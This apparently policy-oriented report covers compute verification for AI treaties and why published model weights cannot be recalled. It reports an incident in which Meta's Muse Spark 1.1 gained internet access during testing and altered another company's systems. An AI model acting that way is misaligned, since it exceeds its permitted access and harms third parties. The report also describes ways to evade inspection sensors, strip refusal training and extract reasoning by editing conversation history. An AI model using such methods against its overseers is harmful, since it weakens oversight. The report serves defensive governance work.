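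The number of those chips is growing quickly. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

If the additions continue to grow at that rate, the total stock will grow at about the same rate. Starting from roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and ignoring retirements, the effect of a delay would be:

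| Agreement begins at the end of | World stock (H100-equivalents) | If 1% is undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 |
| 2026 | About 50 million | About 500,000 |
| 2027 | About 125 million | About 1.25 million |

If tracking had started at the end of 2025, the undeclared 1% would have been enough for about 67 clusters like Mistral's. Two years later, it would be enough for more than 400.

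Better searching can offset some of this growth, but perhaps not all of it. When Epoch AI's catalogue covered 15% of a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, about 17 million were missing from it. The catalogue now covers 46%, but if the stock has since doubled to 40 million, about 22 million are missing.

Delay also gives governments and companies time to prepare. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled memory before new American export controls, and a state that expected a treaty could move chips to a secret site during the talks. Manufacturers could make this harder by starting now to record the serial number and buyer of every chip they sell. Inspectors could then compare the first declarations with these records, and would know which buyers to ask about missing chips.

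## What an international monitoring body would need

Foreign inspectors generally lack the access they would need to count chips, time their replies and search for undeclared sites, so a treaty would have to grant it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans, so their draft goes well beyond monitoring. But a body that only kept a chip registry would need most of the same powers.

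### Powers on paper

| Power | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|
| Declarations | Each country lists its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, with locations and any serial numbers, and updates the list at least every 90 days |
| Registry of transfers | Countries give 14 days' notice before AI chips move, and wait for approval |
| Access to factories | Monitors follow chips from fabrication to installation, and factories they cannot monitor stop making AI chips |
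| Access to data centres | Inspectors and instruments continuously check what declared chips are doing |
| Challenge inspections | A country admits inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year |
| Protection of secrets | Inspectors pass on only what bears on the agreement, and take no data out of training facilities |
| Response to violations | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

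A technical body would run the system under an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council could act only if both agreed, even on challenge inspections, so China could block an inspection if the United States suspected a site there.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. This rule is better, but it needs a larger council, and the two superpowers would have to accept that they could be outvoted on inspections of their own territory. The draft instead lets each of them run its own checks, with full access to the technical body's records. A treaty could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, an option that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises.

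### How nuclear inspectors keep accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and much of this work is bookkeeping. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that each facility gives the agency an itemised list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares this list with earlier records and its inspectors' own measurements, much as a chip registry would compare expected and actual stock.

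Inspectors also need to know how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if none had been stolen.

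Chips come in whole units, so this kind of measurement error doesn't arise. But inspectors would still need a significant quantity. It would depend on the training run they were trying to prevent and how soon they could expect to notice it:

chips needed = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds available)

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They assume that an H100 in training reaches half its peak 8-bit speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, finishing a run of 10²⁴ operations in 30 days would take about 390 H100s, or 49 ordinary servers. A run of 10²⁵ operations, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, would take about 3,900 H100s over the same period. Unlike the plutonium figure, which depends on physics and stays the same, the number of chips needed for a given level of ability falls as algorithms improve.

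The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It employs about 2,500 people and spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear safeguards, about the price of 50 to 60 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. An AI body could be a similar size if it monitored only data centres above 10 MW, since the 2023 estimate put their number between 335 and 1,325. If it had to monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s, it would need far more inspectors, unless countries first moved small clusters into shared buildings, as the draft proposes.

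### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared and found no diversion, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. But the protocol is voluntary, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

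In the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency's measurements in North Korea did not match the country's declaration. After receiving intelligence from member states, the agency demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions did not end its nuclear weapons programme.

Member states' intelligence also helped the IAEA uncover undeclared enrichment in Iran. More than two decades of inspections and sanctions followed, and a 2015 deal limited enrichment for a time. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined nine days later, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

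The Iraq case is the main reason to give an AI monitoring body the right, from the start, to search undeclared sites. The other two cases are about what happens after inspectors find something. Scher and colleagues would settle this in advance by authorising "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, which other members would promise not to treat as aggression. The United States and China each seem unlikely to ratify a clause that lets the other bomb its data centres. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave this threat unstated, as similar agreements often do.

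### Where chips differ from plutonium

Chips resemble fissile material in ways that make inspection easier. Few plants can make them, they can't be copied, and a large project needs many of them.

AI chips are harder to detect than uranium enrichment equipment. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone, but chips leave no such trace in a building after they are removed.

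Most AI chips also belong to private companies, which use tens of millions of them for ordinary business such as search and advertising. This makes undeclared chips harder to interpret than undeclared plutonium, which is alarming whatever its owner says it is for. The owner of 400 undeclared H100s might be a secret weapons laboratory or a start-up that forgot to declare them.

Hidden chips are less of a problem than hidden plutonium because they don't stay useful for as long. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a secret stock stays dangerous indefinitely. Chips wear out within a few years, and newer ones soon outperform them.

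*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* raises a deeper objection to the nuclear comparison. It argues that inspectors can count centrifuges but have no equivalent way to measure what an AI system can do, and that checking capabilities may require an inspector as capable as the system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also stresses that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements. The objection is strong against a treaty that limits what models can do, but weaker against one that limits chips or training operations, which inspectors can measure. However, limiting chips or training operations would control the danger only indirectly.

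### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regulates goods that are more like chips. Private companies make and use many of these chemicals, some in enormous quantities.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts these chemicals into three lists. A country may hold no more than one tonne of those on the strictest list, which have few peaceful uses. For chemicals that industry uses in bulk, a plant must be declared only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and can be inspected only if it makes more than 200 tonnes. The OPCW can oversee a worldwide industry with about 500 staff and around €80 million a year partly because it leaves small users alone.

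An AI monitoring body could use similar tiers, with permanent inspectors at the largest sites and occasional visits to smaller ones. Scher and colleagues consider phasing in declarations by size, giving countries 10 days to declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They warn that this would give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

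The OPCW has a good record with countries that cooperate. Members declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. By 2023, members had destroyed all the weapons they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017.

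In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, possibly because asking for one amounts to a public accusation. Inspections were more routine under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds in the first few years. An AI treaty would probably work better if it gave each side an annual quota of inspections that required no accusation.

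### Broader and narrower proposals

Other proposals ask states to accept much less than a ban on large training runs. In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, suggests an international consortium with a Global Compute Registry. Owners of large clusters would report where the clusters are, how much capacity they have, and who may use them and for what. The registry would publish yearly totals, and the consortium would develop standards for responsible use.

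| Proposal | Threshold | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, approval for training above 10²² operations, a ban above 10²⁴ | Technical body under a US–China council |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Use of thousands of AI chips for several months | Mainly concerned with methods of verification |
| CFG | "Large-scale" clusters, with no figure | Consortium backed by the G7 and open to all countries |

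The ban in the first row would cover models that already exist, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose main training run was about ten times the limit. The draft would let people keep using existing models but forbid retraining them with more than 10²³ operations.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises two further designs. Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that stop working after a set number of operations.

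*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements rather than committing to a single treaty, and makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, describes the ideal as a system that demonstrates compliance while keeping each side's most important secrets safe. By that standard, the registry is the easiest to accept because it requires no access to code or models, but it relies on owners to report truthfully what their chips are doing.

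### Checking what chips are doing

A company can use the same 10,000 H100s to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Neither a chip registry nor a location ping would detect the difference, so inspectors have to confirm that the chips are doing the declared work and nothing else.

One approach is to account for chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The site declares its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the unverified remainder must be too small for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a run the draft bans. To rule out a forbidden run spread over a year, inspectors would have to verify 99.7% of the year's chip-hours.

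*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep logs of their activity for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the other's chipmaker |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
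| Analog sensors | Power meters and other instruments estimate total activity, while a secure cluster re-runs samples of declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
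| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

The bottom three need little new technology and could start soon. The top three give more direct evidence of what a chip did, but according to the same paper, states could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

Inspectors could check declared work by re-running a sample of it, but two runs of the same job can give slightly different results because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order. *OVIG* (2026), a study of ways to verify training, calls exact replay difficult to deploy in optimised systems. If inspectors accept small differences, someone could hide some cheating within that margin. Cryptographic proofs can give stronger guarantees, but they still require too much computation for routine use with large models.

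Sensors have done well in a small test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to one Nvidia H200 and built a monitor that learned only from permitted work. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. But an operator who secretly trained a model while inspectors recorded the baseline could leave the monitor unable to detect training, without setting off an alarm. The test also used a model with only 168 million parameters, and a cluster of thousands of chips could behave very differently.

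Inspectors could instead make forbidden training impractical by restricting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the huge updates that chips exchange while training a model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, but it could become less effective as developers learn to train models with less communication between chips.

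Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. A meter inside each chip that counts its operations could take up less than 1% of an H100's circuitry, but it still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A treaty signed soon would therefore need inspectors inside data centres. The draft from Scher and colleagues would require chips to stay switched off if inspectors could not verify how they were used.

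### Equipment that two rivals can trust

An American company would worry that a Chinese-made sensor in its data centre could be used to steal its models, and Chinese inspectors would worry that an American-made one could give them false readings. The two sides could agree on an open design and build the devices in batches. Each side would then take apart a random sample before the rest went into service.

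The two countries could build small clusters for re-running work, with guards from both sides protecting them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing the need for trust in another way, by recording all traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This is a design rather than a working system.

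Ansari argues that equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. This goal is more realistic against a state, which could probably defeat any device eventually but might not want others to find out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a mixed system in which secure processors beside the chips certify compliance and an international body audits disputed cases.

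The United States and the Soviet Union made do with limited access under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could stay at the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but not go inside the factories. Inspectors at a data centre's gate could likewise check that no chips left. They could learn something from its power use and network traffic, but not enough to rule out forbidden training.

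### What each country would give up

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it would have the most to open to inspection. Under the draft, inspectors from both superpowers would have to approve any training run above 10²² operations, on site and in writing. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in about a week. Developers would also have to show the technical body's staff their training code and data. American companies would regard this as handing their most valuable secrets to competitors, regardless of the confidentiality rules.

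China would have to open SMIC's factories to monitoring. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and ways to make them, which could leave China permanently behind TSMC. In return, sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, so Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips if they accepted monitoring. This large concession may be China's strongest reason to join.

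Taiwan would have to let monitors into TSMC, but China would object to Taiwan signing as a state. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Taiwan's agreement with the IAEA and the United States, which allows IAEA inspections even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The harder problem is that the council could cap the world's annual production of AI chips, which would give Beijing, but not Taiwan, a say over Taiwan's most important industry.

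The Netherlands would lose control over ASML's exports. Every sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both council members, so China could block a sale to TSMC and the United States could block one to SMIC. The Dutch government would have no vote unless the council expanded.

Importing countries such as Malaysia would have to register their clusters and wait for approval to move chips. In return, they would get chips more easily than under the American rules of November 2026, while countries that stayed out would face a presumption of denial. Many would probably join on those terms, but they might resent having two countries make the decisions.

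### Starting with the producers

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could start a registry without China. They would cover nearly all new production, because Huawei's output is still very small compared with Nvidia's. CFG similarly suggests starting with the G7 while keeping membership open to China. Two precedents are CoCom, through which Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits trade in nuclear technology.

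Such a coalition could agree on serial numbers, record every transfer and investigate missing chips together. It could also test sensors and inspections in its own data centres before asking a rival to accept them. But it could not inspect sites in China, and China would probably see it as another form of export control.

A coalition could therefore reasonably start counting chips, but it would be poorly suited to limiting AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The producers also have limited time to act. These plans depend on chipmaking being concentrated, and Ansari warns that this may not last much longer than it takes to develop the hardware.

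### Official talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed AI risks but have not agreed to let anyone count their chips. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither has inspection powers. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has gone into more technical detail in a brief on verification, which, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, covers independent checks of how developers train their systems, what those systems can do and whether safety testing was adequate.

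The United States and China agreed in 2024 to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, with the next exchange due by November. Scher and colleagues had listed hotlines between the two governments, chip tracking, and sharing the locations of large data centres among the steps to take before a treaty.

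## Why published model weights cannot be recalled

A recall of published model weights would achieve very little even if it reached 99% of the copies, because anyone who still had a copy could make as many more as they liked. Missing an undeclared chip matters much less, because it gives its owner only one chip's computing power, and inspectors who miss it this year may find it next year.

### From one upload to many copies

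A release begins when the developer uploads the weights, usually to Hugging Face and in many separate files because the whole is so large. How long a user needs to download them is simple to calculate:

download time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ connection speed

A trillion weights at four bits each come to four trillion bits, or 500 GB. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the download takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

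Some real models are larger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). That would come to 1.4 terabytes, but the model takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), probably because some of the weights are in a more precise format.

| Model | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
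|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with a trillion weights | 500 GB | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | At least 800 GB | 18 hours | 1 hour 47 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3 hours 28 minutes | 21 minutes |

A developer who regretted a release the next morning would already be too late to recall the weights. Copies also start to appear at other web addresses. One copy of K3 on Hugging Face includes Moonshot AI's model card and weight files of about 17 GB each, numbered as parts of a 96-file set. Willison reports that by 27 July 2026, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models.

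Other people publish modified versions. The chipmaker AMD compressed V4-Pro and released it as *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4* (2026) under the same MIT licence. After DeepSeek updated the model in August, a team called 6block compressed the new version to less than four bits per weight (*DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 GGUF*). At two bits per weight, V4-Pro would take up about 400 GB, though compression this heavy usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

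Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist. Tech for Dev, a third-party directory, lists 5.8 million downloads of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The directory labels this an all-time figure, but it may be a monthly count, because the total listed for GPT-2, which has been public since 2019, is only 16.5 million. Downloads are a poor measure of copies in any case, because a company starting up 50 servers might download the same file 50 times and a student might delete it the same evening. Hugging Face also can't count copies that people pass on by hard drive.

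Counts of derivatives, the models that people make from other models, are just as uncertain. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, had 151,448 derivatives, and 180 to 210 new ones appeared every day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. The two companies may define a derivative differently, or Alibaba may be including models on other websites. Researchers have few other sources, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) also takes its figures on open models mainly from Hugging Face's public data.

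### The LLaMA leak and Mistral's torrent

The best-known attempt to take back a model's weights was Meta's, after its language model LLaMA leaked in 2023. On 24 February, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The package contained four models with a total of 118 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format at the time, the models would take up about 236 GB and take about half an hour to download at a gigabit per second.

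The link was for BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another rather than from a central server. Anyone who has some of the pieces can supply them to others, so no single company can take the file down, and it stays available as long as the people still connected have a complete set between them.

Meta sent takedown requests to the websites it could identify. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one user's GitHub repository had gone offline after such a request, but that 4chan members were by then claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, named one repository, llama-dl, and alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

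One notice could reach 403 repositories because GitHub records which ones are copies of which. No such record exists for files on private computers, and by the date of the notice people had been able to download LLaMA for more than two weeks. The takedowns made the model harder to find but did not recover the copies people had already downloaded. Meta soon stopped trying to keep such models private. In April 2024, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) singled out Meta for its commitment to releasing increasingly powerful models for download.

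In December 2023 the company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B by posting a BitTorrent link. NTIA's *Background*, part of a report by the American government's telecommunications agency, points out that BitTorrent's design prevents any one party from controlling distribution. The release shows that a developer can publish a model without relying on a platform that might later remove the file. It doesn't test whether a takedown would have worked, because Mistral wanted people to have the model.

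Takedown requests can still help. GitHub told the NTIA that most content posted online remains obscure unless platforms help people find it. The NTIA also expects legal measures to matter more for large or heavily used models, because their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

### Deleting, revoking and repairing

If a developer deletes the original file, people can no longer download it from that address, but the copies they already have are unaffected. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked 15 notable releases from June and July 2026, which had 4.3 million downloads between them over 30 days, from the original repositories alone. That is an average of about 290,000 each. Suppose only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, so that 290 people had one, and each had a 99% chance of deleting it on request. The chance that every copy would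 disappear is then

0.99²⁹⁰ ≈ 5%

In practice the people most likely to refuse are those the developer is most worried about.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that deleting a model can still slow its spread. Deletion could affect casual users considerably, because they mostly get their models from the same places. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of Hugging Face repositories account for 99.2% of downloads.

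Revoking a licence changes what people may lawfully do with their copies. Whether a developer can revoke a licence depends on its terms. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone copy, modify and distribute the model for free, with conditions for large businesses. It has no clause allowing Moonshot to end it. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, however, Meta can terminate the Llama licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the model and anything derived from it.

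A company that sells a product built on Llama would have to take such a demand seriously, because Meta could find and sue it. Meta can't easily do the same to an anonymous user, and can't check whether that user has deleted the weights. Enforcement is even harder across borders. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

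Developers of ordinary software can't recall old copies either, but they can usually persuade users to install a fixed version, because a flaw such as a security hole in a browser puts the users themselves at risk. With AI models, as Withers points out, the danger may instead come from the user. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to replace a model that provides it with one that refuses. Models are also harder to fix, because no one can find the fault by reading the weights the way a programmer reads code.

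The developer of a closed model can change the version on its servers, and every customer gets the change at once. But DeepSeek's August update did not change the April weights on other people's machines, or the versions others had made from them. AMD's compressed edition, for example, is based on the original V4-Pro.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer could withdraw a harmful model and offer a safer replacement, so that people abandon the old one sooner. This should work on users who simply want the best model available. But the old model keeps all its abilities, and Withers warns that new techniques and tools could unlock worrying capabilities in weights that are already public.

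### Tracing a copy

The NTIA, Withers and the UK AI Security Institute all conclude that developers can't take back widely available weights, and the way people copy and share files leaves little doubt about this. That doesn't rule out preventing a release, tracing copies, or making a model less dangerous before publishing it.

A developer can watermark a model by slightly changing its weights to form a pattern that the developer can later test for. Investigators can also study a model's "heritage" by comparing its weights with those of known models, since separately trained models are very unlikely to have closely matching weights. Either method could show that a supposedly new model is a modified copy of an old one. The UK AI Security Institute says people can get around these techniques with some effort, but compares them to fingerprinting, which is useful in criminal investigations even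 though criminals can wear gloves.

Fingerprints and watermarks can help investigators identify a copy of a model they have found, but not locate other copies. If a suspect offers the model only through an API, investigators may be unable to examine its weights and would have to judge from its answers.

A watermark in a public release also doesn't show who passed the model on, because everyone downloads the same file. In a restricted release, the developer could give each recipient a slightly different version. Meta approved LLaMA's first users case by case, so individual marks might have shown whose copy reached 4chan, if they survived any attempt to remove them. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle is probably getting websites that distribute models to adopt these methods. A website that checked every upload could spot altered copies of a withdrawn model, but its checks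 wouldn't affect copies shared by BitTorrent.

Developers can also watermark a model's output by hiding a signal in its text or images. This helps researchers study how AI-generated content spreads. However, users of an open-weight model control the software that adds the signal and can turn it off.

Published weights can sometimes be traced, but much less reliably than chips, because exact copies of a file cannot be told apart.

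### How well safeguards survive

The same problem of user control affects model safeguards, including filters that check a user's questions and the model's answers. A company that runs a closed model can keep the filters on its servers, but anyone who downloads a model can leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute still recommends supplying filters with open models because they protect against accidents and stop unsophisticated users.

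Safeguards inside the model don't last much longer. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have tried to make this training resistant to tampering. According to the same institute, people can undo current versions in minutes with only dozens of training examples. The training mostly changes how a model responds rather than what it knows. Withers wrote in 2024 that such training had largely failed to remove the underlying capabilities.

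Users can weaken these safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which people retrained models for harmless purposes and made them less safe, and standard tests often did not detect the change. This is a concern for the many thousands of derivative models online, since few of their makers are likely to run thorough safety tests.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face has thousands of models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for extra safety tests.

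OpenAI had prepared for this before the release by training gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks and testing the result. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. If that was right, the stripped versions add little to the risk, because OpenAI based its case for publishing on the worst the model could do, without counting on refusals. Özcan and colleagues object that each new open model raises the level of danger that already exists, which makes the next release easier to justify.

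Filtering the training data is more promising. If a developer removes texts on subjects such as biological weapons before training, the finished model has much less dangerous knowledge for anyone to uncover. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI (a non-profit research group) and the University of Oxford, filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, with no significant loss of performance. According to the Institute, Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones.

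These results are good evidence that a developer can make an open model lastingly less harmful, though not harmless. A determined attacker may still be able to overcome a tenfold improvement on defences that fail within minutes, especially if they already have the texts that were filtered out. Filters also make mistakes when sorting huge amounts of web text, and researchers don't yet fully understand how training data leads to dangerous abilities. Filtering will probably work better for biological weapons, a fairly distinct subject, than for hacking, which relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

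The institute's researchers rate training-data filtering and full-access audits as the two most important techniques for open models, though they call their ratings best guesses. In a full-access audit, testers can modify the model as an attacker would and measure the worst it can do. Developers have to use both techniques before they release the weights, because nobody can filter the training data of a model that is already public, and an audit that finds a serious danger after release comes too late to keep the weights private.

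## Where the release of weights can still be controlled

Before publication, a developer can keep a model private for as long as its security holds, and a government may be able to order it to. After publication, governments can still put pressure on the websites that distribute the file, the cloud companies that run it and the businesses that build products on it. "Impossible" is therefore the wrong word for controlling open-weight models, although every point of control has gaps:

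| Point of control | Who can act | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to publish | The developer, or a government with power over it | Similar models from other developers |
| Security against theft | The developer | Some insiders, and rivals who train on the model's answers |
| Tests before release | Developers, outside testers, regulators | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| Hosting platforms | Hugging Face and similar websites | BitTorrent, private copies, websites abroad |
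| Cloud providers | Companies that rent out AI chips | Users with their own hardware, foreign clouds |
| Liability of deployers | Courts, regulators, government buyers | Criminals and anonymous users |

### The companies that decide

Few companies can make a leading open-weight model. Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The American start-up Reflection AI released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, in October.

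A longer list would include companies that have published large models before or have said they will. A bill in the US Senate names ten Chinese developers, and Meituan is an eleventh. Adding Reflection AI, Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France brings the total to 17 companies in three countries. The list may leave out a few, and some of the 17 released no model close to the best in 2026. Even so, a government could talk to every company on it in a week.

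These companies sometimes withhold a model's weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights in late 2026. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

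Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot acted after the Chinese government proposed export controls on such technology, so government pressure probably played a part. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep a flagship model to themselves, and the two influences are hard to separate from outside.

One company achieves little by withholding a model if another releases one that is just as capable. Özcan and colleagues note that a model one developer considers too dangerous to release can come from another developer with hardly any evaluation. Developers have no common standard for when to release a model.

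### Keeping private weights private

Withholding a model's weights only matters if nobody steals them. Because the files are large, a developer can slow theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. At 10 megabits per second, copying DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take more than seven days, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic has used limits on outgoing traffic since 2025. These limits don't stop an employee from copying the weights to a hard drive and carrying it out, so developers also have to control who can enter the building and connect devices to the machines. Sharing weights with a select group also risks a leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

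Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model.

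*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by preventing users from editing the conversation history, which was a way to extract the model's reasoning. The company also built a system to detect bulk extraction and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says these measures cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90–99%. Nobody outside the company has confirmed those figures, but The Business Times' sources say that better defences against distillation helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

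### Testing before publication

A regulator could require developers to test a model before they publish it, and forbid publication if the model fails. The American government began a voluntary review of advanced models in 2026, but the review apparently leaves out open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this makes no sense and uses Meta as an example. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained access to the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. It would be odd to require less of Meta for 1.2, since it could never take back the weights once they were published.

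The usual objection is that tests are pointless because users can strip out an open model's safeguards. A full-access audit doesn't rely on those safeguards, which is a better reply than MacCarthy's. MacCarthy points out that people can remove safety features from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them, but the provider of a closed model can close the account of a customer who does it.

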